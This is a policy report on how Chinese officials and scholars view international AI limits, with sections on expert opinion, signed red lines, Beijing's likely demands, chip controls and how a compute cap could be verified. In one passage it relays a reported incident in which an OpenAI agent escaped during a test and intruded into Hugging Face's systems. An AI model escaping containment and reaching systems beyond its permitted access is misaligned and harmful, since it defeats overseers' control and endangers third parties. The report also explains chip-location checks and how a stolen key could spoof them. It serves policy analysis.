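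| Rules on use: other weapons | Ban autonomous weapons that nobody can stop | The 2023 call to action; by Bessent's account, human involvement in major operations | Nothing binding that is specific to AI |
| Rules on use: civilian AI | Prevent misuse and keep AI under human control | General declarations at Bletchley and Paris | China's own rules for chatbots and other services |
| Incident reports | Willing to exchange information about risks | A channel with Washington, September 2026 | No public sign that the channel operates |
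| Caps on capability or pace | AI should advance with "both speed and stability" | Nothing | Nothing |
| Caps on computing power | Opposes American chip controls and plans more data centres | Nothing | American export controls, which China never accepted |

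## What do Chinese scholars and think tanks say about AI arms control?

Many Chinese experts are more open to limits on AI than Beijing's replies to Dario Amodei in September suggest, but they disagree about which limits. Some see American calls to slow down as an attempt to contain China. Others want China to keep developing AI quickly and restrict only systems that behave dangerously. Several of the country's best-known computer scientists have signed calls for international red lines, and at least two have called for a ban on superintelligence. Specialists in security and arms control mostly recommend smaller steps, because they doubt that the methods used to control nuclear weapons would work for AI.

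### How much weight to give an expert

None of these people can commit China to anything, but some are much closer to the government than others.

| Institution | Link to the state | What its experts' views might show |
|---|---|---|
| China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) | Part of the Ministry of State Security | How the security services see a problem |
| China Institute of International Studies (CIIS) | Part of the foreign ministry | Positions that diplomats are preparing or testing |
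| Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), Tsinghua University | A university centre whose founding director, Fu Ying, was a vice foreign minister | Ideas that officials hear and may later adopt |
| Peng Cheng Laboratory, Shenzhen | A state-backed research laboratory | The interests of scientists who build AI with public money |
| Global Times | A Party newspaper | Arguments the Party is content to see in print |

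An expert with good access to officials knows more about their thinking but is less free to disagree with them. If a CICIR researcher published an article endorsing a verified cap on compute, that would be important news, because the ministry that oversees the institute would probably have allowed it. Outsiders would learn little about the Chinese government's views from the same article by an independent blogger.

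Scholars in China risk their careers if they contradict a settled policy, so their agreement with the official line is weak evidence of what they believe. Their disagreement is more informative. Global Times usually quotes experts who support the government's position, while MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements from officials and prominent figures to show that China wants to coordinate. Because both choose quotations that fit a particular view, neither can show how common that view is.

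### A slowdown as containment

In the week after Amodei's September essay, Global Times published several English-language articles in which Chinese experts questioned the motives behind it. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) that American companies were nervous about China's progress and wanted everyone else to slow down while they kept going. Ma predicted that "no company will actually slow down".

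That prediction was too sweeping. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. But six weeks is tiny compared with the ten years in *AI 2040*, and the delay doesn't show that Anthropic would hold back for long if its rivals didn't.

Other experts made a more careful argument, which doesn't require the companies to be lying. In Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), Liu Dian of Fudan University points out that safety tests and outside audits cost money, which established companies can afford more easily than newcomers. Rules of that kind could therefore slow competitors more than leaders, even if the leaders proposed them sincerely. Zhang Xiaorong, who runs a technology research institute in Beijing, thinks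 the American companies want to turn a temporary lead into permanent rules. He also links the timing of Amodei's essay to Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public. (David Sacks, a former White House AI official, made a similar accusation, so this suspicion isn't peculiar to China.)

Liu's argument would also apply to small American companies, and Alibaba and Tencent could easily pay for the tests. The argument better explains why start-ups might oppose a rule than why China as a whole should.

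Xin Qiang, an expert on the United States at Fudan, leaves more room for an agreement. In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), he says that AI governance shouldn't lock in existing advantages or hold back other countries. But he worries that a winner-takes-all race would leave the major powers without basic coordination or safeguards. His standard would rule out a freeze at today's levels, but it might allow a ceiling that China and the United States could both eventually reach.

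Some commentators object to the idea of a race itself. Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, told Qi that Americans assume other countries would treat the United States as it would treat them. Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, made a similar point at a forum in Hong Kong in November 2025. Chen and Chen report in *Chinese and US experts agree that AI use in defence sector* that he blamed Silicon Valley for the American government's belief that countries "squash" one another as companies do.

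Gao Zhikai, a prominent nationalist commentator, told the Chinese news site Guancha in July 2026 that America wanted to practise "AI bullying" and shut China out of the AI revolution. He said China's survival in the coming decades would depend on its ability to play its proper part in AI. Someone who believes that would find it very hard to accept any cap on AI capability.

Some Chinese analysts read American proposals differently. A centre for AI governance at Fudan University examined an Anthropic report that discussed a pause. It said the pause would require leading laboratories in several countries to stop together, subject to effective verification, and concluded that this would need both the United States and China. The centre treated Anthropic's interest in safety as part of the company's long-term positioning, but didn't dismiss the proposal as a trick.

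### "Development is paramount": the Hong Kong forum

On 2 December 2026 the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology held the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum with Tsinghua University and the National University of Singapore. Two days earlier, Amodei and Sam Altman had published essays saying their companies had slowed some internal work. Amodei proposed new American laws, including a wait of 60 to 90 days before companies deploy new capabilities. He also proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human involvement.

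The *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported the experts' response, and Kanchwala and Faisal retell its account. Kanchwala exaggerates the experts' position by calling them "Chinese leaders", when they are senior advisers and academics.

Gao Wen, the adviser who said that "development is paramount", directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory and lectured the Politburo at its 2018 study session on AI. He argued that regulators should focus on making systems trustworthy rather than hold AI back over one concern or another.

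Gao is less hostile to limits than his best-known phrase suggests. He would allow restrictions on systems that can go beyond their original design and on systems that can rewrite their own goals. Both raise risks closer to loss of control than to misuse or political content.

A lot depends on how regulators would interpret Gao's exception. Developers often discover after training that a model can do things they never planned for. The restriction could cover many of the most capable models if unexpected hacking ability counts as exceeding the design, but almost no models if it applies only to systems that escape the computers they run on. His wording also leaves unclear whether regulators could act during training or only after a system had done something alarming.

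Xue Lan, who moderated the session, heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and has chaired the government's expert committee on AI governance. He warned that the companies building the best models may not know in advance when one will cross the boundaries they have set. If he is right, Gao's rule could take effect too late, like the trigger-based regulation in the Five-Year Plan. Regulators would need much better tests, or would have to stop development before the point where they expect trouble. Stopping early would slow development, which Gao doesn't want.

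Gong Ke, who runs an institute that studies China's AI development strategy, said that evidence and market forces should decide how fast AI advances, not powerful figures with vested interests. He regards AI as an engineering system that people built and can control, and recommended civil aviation as a model because it combines strict safety rules with constant innovation.

Aviation is regulated more strictly than Gong's remark about market forces implies. Regulators certify each type of aircraft before it carries passengers, and they can ground a whole fleet. In March 2019, China was the first country to ground the Boeing 737 MAX after its second fatal crash. An AI regulator with similar powers could keep a finished model off the market for months, but it wouldn't control how a company used the model internally, which is where recursive self-improvement would happen.

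Gong also called for mandatory incident reporting, and urged China and the United States to put their new incident channel into practice by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which incidents each side must report. His proposal for the channel is one of the most specific a Chinese expert has made since the two governments announced it in September. The other panellists also saw room for the two countries to cooperate on safety.

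Executives and former officials hold similar views to Gao's. According to Stan (2026) in *'Speed up their pace'*, Eric Xu of Huawei went further in September, saying that Chinese laboratories couldn't yet perceive the risks American ones were reporting and should speed up. His reasoning could support caution later, since Chinese laboratories may start to see the same risks as their models improve.

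Li Meng, a former vice-minister of science and technology, put speed first among four goals for AI at the China Development Forum in March and included "safe and controllable" under the last. But according to the forum's Chinese-language newsletter, he also said that AI must never gain the ability to escape human control, and that preventing this would take international cooperation. Li and Gao both reject the idea that China must choose between fast progress and control. Neither explained at these events what China should do if it did have to choose.

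### The red lines that Chinese scientists have signed

The strongest Chinese support for international limits comes from scientists who take part in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. These meetings began in 2023, and at each one Chinese and Western researchers agree on a joint statement. In March 2024 they met in Beijing and proposed five red lines. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
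- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or similar harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross one of the other lines.

The Chinese signatories included Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua professor who has won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the technology company Baidu; and Xue Lan. The statement also asked governments to register models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds. Governments would then know what companies were training, but the signatories didn't propose a maximum size or a pause.

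At later meetings the participants paid more attention to enforcement. In Venice in September 2024 they called for research on how countries could verify one another's safety claims. In Shanghai in July 2025 they asked governments to commit to red lines that others could verify.

The rule against self-improvement comes closest to limiting the pace of AI. How much it would slow companies depends on what counts as human approval. It would barely slow them if an engineer could approve a whole series of improvements with one click, but it could slow them a lot if a regulator had to approve each new generation. Chinese companies are moving quickly towards self-improving AI. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*.

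Yao and Zhang went further in October 2025, when they signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably and the public strongly supported developing it. This would limit AI capability more strictly than the rising ceiling in *AI 2040*.

Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has also supported a pause for years. In 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He later signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

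They all signed as individuals, so their signatures don't bind their universities or the government. Western organisations also tend to invite Chinese scientists who already share their concerns. But Yao, Zhang and Zeng kept prominent positions after signing, and Xue moderated the discussion in Hong Kong. So the Party evidently tolerates public support for red lines, at least from eminent scientists speaking to an international audience. There is no comparable sign that it has adopted their proposals.

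Fu Ying, the former diplomat, wants cooperation on safety but puts more trust in open technology. At a panel before the Paris AI summit in February 2025, she argued that people can find and fix problems more easily in open-source models. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who signed the same red lines as Yao, answered that criminals can also misuse open models more easily. Their disagreement would matter in any negotiation over which models companies may publish.

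### Doubts about the nuclear model

Chinese security specialists often start from nuclear arms control, but they propose much smaller steps for AI than a treaty on warheads. Their reasons appear in a collection from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, which has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, since 2019.

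*Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) treats the Lima pledge on nuclear weapons as something to build on. Sun Chenghao, a CISS fellow, suggests that Britain, France and Russia could adopt it too. China and the U.S. could then extend it to other powerful strategic weapons, although experts would first have to agree on which ones.

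Sun calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic and says the two countries should also consider the benefits AI could bring there. He would instead have experts break a nuclear crisis into steps and look for red lines at particular points. For example, AI might be allowed to help filter satellite data but not to help choose a target.

Sun sees the secrecy around strategic weapons, the difficulty of verification and the lack of trust as the obstacles to anything more ambitious. He advises Beijing and Washington not to rush into detailed military talks. He sees more room for civilian cooperation and lists loss of control over advanced AI among the risks the two countries share. He also rejects any "G2" in which they would make rules for everyone else. The coalition in Scher and colleagues' draft, led by the two governments, could closely resemble a G2.

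Lu Chuanying, another contributor, points out that nobody knows which technical path will lead to AGI, when it will arrive or how large its effects will be. Nuclear negotiators faced less uncertainty of this kind. Negotiators can count warheads and missiles, but they would struggle to set a limit on a technology whose most dangerous form they can't yet describe. Lu also doubts that governments can leave AGI to industry and only support or regulate it. If this doubt spread in Beijing, it might lead to a larger state role in development before it led to any limits.

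Li Bin, a Tsinghua physicist who advised China's negotiators on the nuclear test ban in the 1990s, attributes Chinese caution to a fear of falling behind in technology. Writing about nuclear weapons in 2016, he argued that Chinese strategists worry about this more than Americans do, and less about one particular enemy, because they associate backwardness with being attacked. That fear doesn't rule out limits on use, since a country can study a technology without deploying it. A cap on research would be harder for them to accept because it would limit learning they consider essential to security.

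Tong Zhao, a Chinese nuclear expert at the Carnegie Endowment, sees a similar reluctance today. He says in *MAD problem* that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior side. This conflicts with the scenarios in which China is eager to sign because it is behind technologically.

Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, focuses on what the two governments could do soon. In March 2026 she wrote in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* that they shared a responsibility not to contribute jointly to "systemic, or even existential, risk". She made practical proposals in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), written three weeks before the Washington summit. She would start with misuse by terrorists and criminals, and suggests voluntary lists of cyber activities that both governments consider unacceptable.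 For failures of advanced systems, she wants a joint technical group to compare testing methods and rules for reporting incidents.

Xiao worries most that one country could mistake an accident for an attack. To show why countries need to talk, she cites an OpenAI agent that reportedly escaped during a test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An open model from Zhipu helped to contain it. If the agent had ended up in a Chinese power company's network, officials in Beijing might have had only hours to decide whether America had attacked them.

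She wants named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies before the two governments attempt a full crisis hotline. She explains that in both countries, the people who understand the most advanced AI work mainly in companies and universities, while officials have the authority to manage a crisis. In the article, she does not propose a cap on capability or compute. She mildly criticizes her own government, saying it had not publicly set out a clear agenda for the talks and so let Americans shape much of it.

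### What readers in China see

Chinese readers received a different account of the Hong Kong forum. Xinhua's Chinese-language report covers the opening speeches on education, law and Hong Kong's role as a bridge between China and the world, but doesn't mention the slowdown, Gao, Gong or Xue. The *People's Daily* overseas edition's report, reprinted in Legal Daily's *"2026人工智能合作与治理国际论坛"在香港举行* (2026), is similar. Editors may have avoided the dispute, or their reporters may have covered the ceremony and left, but two short articles aren't enough to tell which.

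Chinese media do report warnings about AI to domestic readers. On 10 September, two days before Amodei's essay, the website of *Guangming Daily* carried a Global Times report in Chinese on three Anthropic researchers who feared that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, translates the headline, which includes the phrase "doomsday warning". The newspaper's English articles a few days later were much more suspicious of American motives. But by then Amodei had combined his warning with a demand for tighter chip controls, which may explain the change of tone better than the difference in audience does.

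Translation can also soften a message. Xiao's English title refers to "mutual distrust" between Beijing and Washington, but the title of the Chinese version on her centre's website does not. In English she calls it "remarkable" that the two countries had gone more than two years without official talks on AI, while the Chinese text says only that the gap had attracted attention around the world. These changes are small, and the Chinese version keeps her argument that the two countries should cooperate.

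The range of acceptable opinion may be widening. On 16 November the Party journal *Qiushi* published an article warning that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with people's expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports that Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. It goes well beyond the journal's July essay, which described AI as a tool. The November article doesn't call for slowing down, and some readers took it as the journal's opinion rather than a change of policy, but scholars who want to write about loss of control can now cite it.

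### How Chinese media retold *AI 2027*

Much of a Western scenario can be lost before it reaches Chinese readers, as the Chinese reception of *AI 2027* shows. Soon after its release in April 2025, researchers searched Chinese news sites, forums, video platforms and blogs for discussions of it and analysed nine items, nearly all from 4 to 7 April.

The most prominent article appeared on WeChat and then on two large news sites, Sina Finance and The Paper. Its timeline of the scenario described Agent-2 and Agent-4 but removed every reference to China, including the theft of a model by Chinese spies. A blog post on Tencent News left out DeepCent and the rivalry between the US and China, although its author joked that China had woken up ahead of schedule. Another account posted 46 minutes of a three-hour interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander, ending before they discussed the race with China.

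Other writers kept the sensitive parts. One blogger described the merger of China's AI companies, the theft and the Chinese AI's betrayal, but used a nickname for China. Another, in a post that had 24 views, called the scenario science fiction and then discussed Taiwan.

The liveliest discussion was on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, where a thread on *AI 2027* had about 155,000 views. Many contributors objected to China's role as the villain. Some suspected that the authors wanted to influence American policy, and others questioned how difficult it would be to align AI. One took the forecast more seriously because Kokotajlo had made accurate predictions before.

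The omissions don't show what China's leaders thought of the scenario, or whether they had heard of it. The researchers couldn't tell whether a writer, an editor or an official had made the cuts. Several of the nine items repeated the same wrong page count, which suggests that their writers copied one another, so the nine aren't independent. The search would also have missed posts that censors had already deleted.

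The *AI 2027* website was still accessible in China without a VPN, even though the Party loses power in one of its endings. Officials may not have considered superintelligence a sensitive subject, or too few people may have been reading an English website for censors to bother blocking it. A similar search on *AI 2040*, in which Beijing agrees to a deal, would show whether Chinese editors have become more willing to discuss China's role in these scenarios.

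## What would Beijing ask for in return?

Beijing would probably ask for an end to American chip controls and for limits that bind the United States equally and leave China room to catch up. No government has offered China a cap on AI, so Beijing has never stated its terms for one. The best guide is what it already asks for in trade talks, UN debates and speeches.

Most scenarios offer China benefits in exchange for accepting limits. Aschenbrenner proposes offering a share of the peaceful gains and a promise of non-interference, and the MIRI story in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* offers access to older American models. Scher and colleagues give China an equal seat on the council that would run their agreement, and suggest security and access to AI infrastructure as inducements for other countries to join.

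Chinese leaders don't ask for a share of American gains. In his July address in Shanghai, which Xinhua published as *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), Xi presents China as a country that provides benefits to poorer ones. Beijing may therefore not want to sign a treaty that makes it a recipient.

The table lists seven likely demands. The ratings are judgements based on how often Beijing repeats a demand, how specific it is, and whether Beijing has ever turned down a deal over it.

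| Demand | Where it comes from | How firmly Beijing holds it | Could Washington grant it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal status and equal limits | Xi's speeches and China's terms for nuclear talks | Very firmly | Status easily, equal strength hardly |
| No cap that freezes today's ranking | Official attacks on "hegemony"; scholars give the details | Very firmly | Only by letting China draw level |
| Freedom to release open-weight models | Xi's July speech | Firmly, though it may restrict its own companies | Yes, for weaker models |
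| A leading role for the UN and the World AI Cooperation Organization | The foreign ministry and Xi | Firmly in public, flexibly in practice | A UN role perhaps, the new organisation hardly |
| Access and training for developing countries | Xi's July speech | Moderately | Yes, at little cost |
| A concession on Taiwan | Speculation, as far as AI limits go | Taiwan itself very firmly | Words perhaps, arms sales hardly |
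| Relief from chip and equipment controls | Trade talks and official protests | Firmly on equipment, less so on finished chips | By regulation yes, politically with difficulty |

### Equal limits and an open ranking

Equal limits can mean the same rule or the same result. A ban on training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP would apply the same rule to both countries, but the United States would still have several times as much compute. In nuclear talks, China has held out for something closer to the same result by asking the United States to come down to China's level first. In his July speech, Xi opposed "placing one country's security over that of others", which would fit either meaning.

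Washington could easily grant China equal status, through a shared chair or a joint announcement. Agreeing on which country leads in AI would be harder. When Xi met Biden in Lima in 2024, he named China's right to development as one of four red lines, and a permanent second place in AI would be difficult to reconcile with that right.

The two sides could read the draft by Scher and colleagues differently. The draft bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP but lets people keep using existing AI. American companies would therefore keep their better models, and nobody could lawfully train a replacement. A Chinese negotiator might well object that this would keep China behind. Yet Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among their plan's drawbacks.

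A limit on AI capability set above today's best models would suit China better, because both countries could eventually reach it. *AI 2040* proposes something like this. But an American president would have to accept parity with China, and Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

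### Open models

Xi put open source in the first of his four points in July, and Chinese companies have commercial reasons to agree with him. Chinese experts are also suspicious of American motives for restricting open models. Xiao Qian, quoted by Stan, pointed out that Anthropic competes with open models.

Beijing's draft export controls of October would let it withhold a model, so it doesn't regard open release as an absolute right. It would probably object more to foreigners making the decision than to the limits themselves. One compromise would be a joint test, with companies free to publish any model that scored below an agreed level of danger.

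The US government also encouraged open models in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, so it might accept such a test in principle, but agreeing on the level would be harder. In November Bessent called Chinese models that attackers were using "dangerous", AsiaOne reported. A level strict enough to satisfy him would probably rule out models that Chinese companies have already released.

### The UN, the Shanghai organisation and poorer countries

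China has put considerable diplomatic effort into the World AI Cooperation Organization. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will be based. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among them. The agreement describes an independent body that is meant to promote cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", but those aims wouldn't oblige anyone to limit a model.

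Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres said at the organization's launch that AI couldn't be governed by "a handful of countries or a handful of companies". A council of only China and the United States would give Beijing the equality with Washington it wants, but would conflict with Guterres's position. A UN negotiation would please China's partners, but more than 190 governments could then ask for changes.

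Beijing would probably settle for a private deal with Washington that the UN endorsed afterwards. The Security Council, where China has a veto, endorsed the Iran nuclear agreement in this way in 2015. China has already made an exception to its preference for the UN by agreeing to the incident channel with Washington alone.

The Trump administration would resist a larger UN role. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. The administration would be even less likely to let the Shanghai organisation enforce a cap, because the inspectors would be headquartered in one of the two countries they most needed to inspect. It would more readily accept the organisation training officials from other countries.

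Training is also the cheapest item on the list. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars over five years, or fewer than eight per country per year if about 130 countries share them equally. He also promised AI centres with six regional groups, including the African Union, and help for 30 countries to use a Chinese weather-warning system. Washington could match all of these promises for less than the cost of one large data centre.

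A treaty that caps compute could still put Beijing at odds with poorer countries. Scher and colleagues would keep export controls on chips and chipmaking supplies, to stop countries from building superintelligence outside the agreement. China, now a target of such controls, would enforce them, perhaps against some of the governments it currently promises to help. Those governments could object by quoting Xi's warning in July against "creating new historical injustice in AI".

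### Taiwan

There is good evidence that China wants American concessions on Taiwan, but much less evidence that it would demand them in exchange for AI limits. Taiwan was the first of the four red lines Xi gave Biden in Lima. In September 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Xi wanted Trump to say that the United States "opposes" Taiwanese independence, which is stronger than the usual American phrase, "does not support". Beijing has also suspended military and nuclear talks because of disputes over Taiwan, so a crisis there could end even an AI agreement that never mentioned the island.

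Anything beyond this is speculation, including whether Beijing would ask for concessions on Taiwan. The full Chinese text of Xi's July speech doesn't mention Taiwan, but he would probably not have bargained over it in front of foreign delegates at an AI conference. Beijing might raise it if Washington badly wanted a deal. But Beijing calls Taiwan an internal matter, and trading AI limits for American concessions on it would invite Washington to make demands of its own.

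An American president could offer Beijing a statement on Taiwan without Congress's approval. Bill Clinton did this in Shanghai in 1998, when he said the United States didn't support Taiwanese independence. Ending arms sales would be much harder, because a 1979 law commits the United States to making defensive weapons available to Taiwan.

### The chips China could buy and mostly didn't

Beijing has asked for relief from American chip controls. It challenged them at the World Trade Organization in December 2022 and has protested against them in most AI talks since. But when Washington offered limited relief in 2026, the Chinese government blocked most of it, which casts doubt on the common assumption that chip relief would be Beijing's main demand in a deal.

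The chip was Nvidia's H200, which is about as fast as an H100 but has more memory. After a summit with Xi in 2025, Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy it, and in January 2026 the United States began considering export licences case by case. It approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

Beijing then added its own restrictions. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company's American allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, but that most had to stay outside the mainland. Ten full allowances would total a million chips, while Chinese officials were reportedly planning to approve fewer than 200,000 for import. They reportedly wanted companies to use these for training and to run finished models on Chinese chips.

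By early November, about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's approval to enter the mainland, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). They had more than seven times the computing power of Huawei's Horinger campus. By Epoch AI's median estimate, they would have added roughly 30 per cent to the AI compute China had at the end of 2025.

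On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping US-approved AI chips to China and had no current plans to resume. It had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the previous quarter. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that she didn't explain why shipments had stopped.

Three days later Bessent said the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, but that there was a "paucity of orders". He attributed this to China's efforts to build its own chips, which he thought were "probably many years behind".

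Orders were few because Beijing held them back, even though Chinese companies still wanted American chips. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times as much as a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that American rules allowed, worth over $35 billion at list prices.

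### Is self-sufficiency making relief less valuable?

China's leaders probably see drawbacks in buying finished chips from America. Huawei could later lose a customer for every H200 that a company imports. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told the Associated Press that each country wants to make sure the other can't create a "tech chokepoint". An American offer to sell more chips doesn't remove the chokepoint, because Washington can still cut off the supply whenever it likes.

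But China is turning chips away even though Huawei still can't meet demand at home. If China's leaders came to believe that the next two years would decide the AI race, they would value the chips in Hong Kong much more.

Beijing would value looser controls on memory and chipmaking equipment more, because these would help China make its own chips. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese officials had told experts in Washington they wanted looser controls on high-bandwidth memory, the main bottleneck in Huawei's production. Washington would be more reluctant to agree for the same reason. A chipmaking machine can produce new chips for a decade or more, whereas a chip wears out or becomes obsolete within a few years.

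On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting chips abroad. According to Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies must now identify their end users, and chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need extra licences. Washington was making it harder for Chinese companies to use American chips abroad while Beijing was keeping most of the H200s off the mainland.

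Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes the measure as an interim final rule, which officials issue first and can revise after hearing comments. The administration could therefore loosen it without new legislation. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed earlier restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China, so he already treats chip controls as part of the wider US-China relationship.

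Congress might take away that freedom. One Senate proposal would let lawmakers review licences for selling advanced AI chips to China, and the House has passed a bill extending the controls to remote access. Relief has also become harder to defend because procurement records show that a university with close ties to China's army bought H200s in October despite being on an American blacklist (*Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite U.S. blacklist, records show*, 2026).

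Xi agreed to the incident channel in September while the earlier controls were in place, and he still met Trump in Shenzhen after the new rule came out. Beijing therefore doesn't require chip relief for talks or light agreements, but it is unknown whether it would require relief for a cap.

### Relief strengthens the country being limited

Supplying China with chips would make a deal more attractive to Beijing, but it would also make China a stronger competitor if the deal failed. Lee asked what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States restricted China's access to the best chips.

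The invented trailing state would sign a freeze because it has only a 20 per cent chance of winning the race. If the leader tries to secure the treaty by delivering chips in advance, and they raise that chance to 40 per cent, racing becomes worth as much to the trailing state as an honest freeze, so it has no reason left to sign. The value of racing to the leader also falls from 60 to 20.

The danger is smaller if both countries have already put their chips under inspection. China could then use imported chips to run existing models in factories and hospitals, and inspectors would notice a forbidden training run. But only the most intrusive kind of cap would include such inspections. Under a looser agreement on the pace of development, China would use the extra chips to compete.

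**Phased relief.** Washington could release chips in stages as China kept its promises, for instance 150,000 of the chips in Hong Kong each quarter for a year. But it couldn't take them back. If China left the agreement after six months, China would keep 300,000 chips, equal to nearly four Horingers. Beijing would worry that a later president might stop the releases halfway. Iran got sanctions relief in January 2016 after inspectors had confirmed its first steps, and Trump withdrew from that agreement in 2018. The Soviet Union objected to a similar sequence in the Baruch Plan.

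Chinese companies could rent American chips in data centres abroad, and the owners could cut them off if China broke the agreement. This would be the easiest form of relief for Washington to reverse, so Beijing would value it least. The November rule also makes such renting harder.

**Monitored chips.** The United States could sell chips that report their location, or chips that run finished models well but connect to other chips too slowly for a large training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers the slow connections feasible with minor changes to existing technology if inspectors can visit. It expects most other methods to need years of research. Beijing would also have to accept hardware that a rival had designed to watch or restrain it. In July 2025, China's Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia over fears that its H20 chip, made for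 the Chinese market, could be tracked or shut down from abroad.

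## Would Beijing trust verification, and accept being inspected?

Beijing would probably accept some inspections of Chinese AI sites, but a strict cap on compute would require far more access than China has ever given foreigners. Beijing would also struggle to believe that the United States was keeping to such a cap, because America has so much more compute to hide. A government could trust verification of its rival without accepting inspection of its own data centres, or the reverse, though scenarios tend to treat the two as a single question of trust.

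### How inspectors would check a cap

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the job in two. Inspectors have to check that declared chips are doing what their owners say, and that nobody is using undeclared ones. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues shows what this might involve:

1. Within 120 days, each government moves every cluster larger than 16 H100s to a declared site. It gives a joint technical body a register of the chips' locations, types and serial numbers, and updates it at least every 90 days.
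2. It gives 14 days' notice before moving chips, and inspectors may watch the move. A broken chip counts as a working one until the technical body has certified its destruction.
3. Before any training run above 10²² FLOP, the government shows the technical body the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute.
4. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. They check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list.
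5. The technical body can ask for copies of the model during training, and can order a pause if the model behaves worryingly. Inspectors can't take data or storage devices away.

A rival would learn much more from all this than whether a country was complying. The register amounts to a map of the country's AI industry. Scher and colleagues write that chips gathered in fewer places are easier to watch and "disable if necessary". A weaker country could see that as helping its rival choose targets, especially since Hendrycks and colleagues have discussed strikes on data centres.

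Inspectors who read training code would also learn how unreleased models work, and they could leave with that knowledge without copying any files. The United States would have more to lose from this because its companies are ahead. China would probably worry more about exposing its sites to attack.

### Which methods are ready

| Method | What it reveals besides compliance | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
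| Chip registers and physical counts | Where a country's compute is | Usable now, with access to sites |
| Inspectors inside data centres and labs | Security arrangements, unreleased models and research plans | Usable now |
| Checking a chip's location remotely | Its rough location | Possible soon, but chips need better protection against tampering |
| Activity logs built into chips | Potentially everything the chip does | Needs years of work |
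| Monitoring devices attached to data centres | The size and type of each job, perhaps its content | Needs research, though some could fit existing chips |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Who the key researchers are and what they know | Usable now, with uncertain results |
| Each side's own intelligence | Whatever its spies and satellites find | Already in use |

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a way to check a chip's location remotely. Servers in known places send the chip a signal and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. But someone who extracted the chip's secret key could make another machine answer for it.

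Recording what chips do is harder. Built-in logs could keep traces of each job, and devices on network cables could record the data passing between chips. In another approach, similar to an audit, inspectors use metered power use to estimate how much work a site's chips have done. They repeat random parts of the declared jobs to see whether the results match, then look for work that the declared jobs don't explain.

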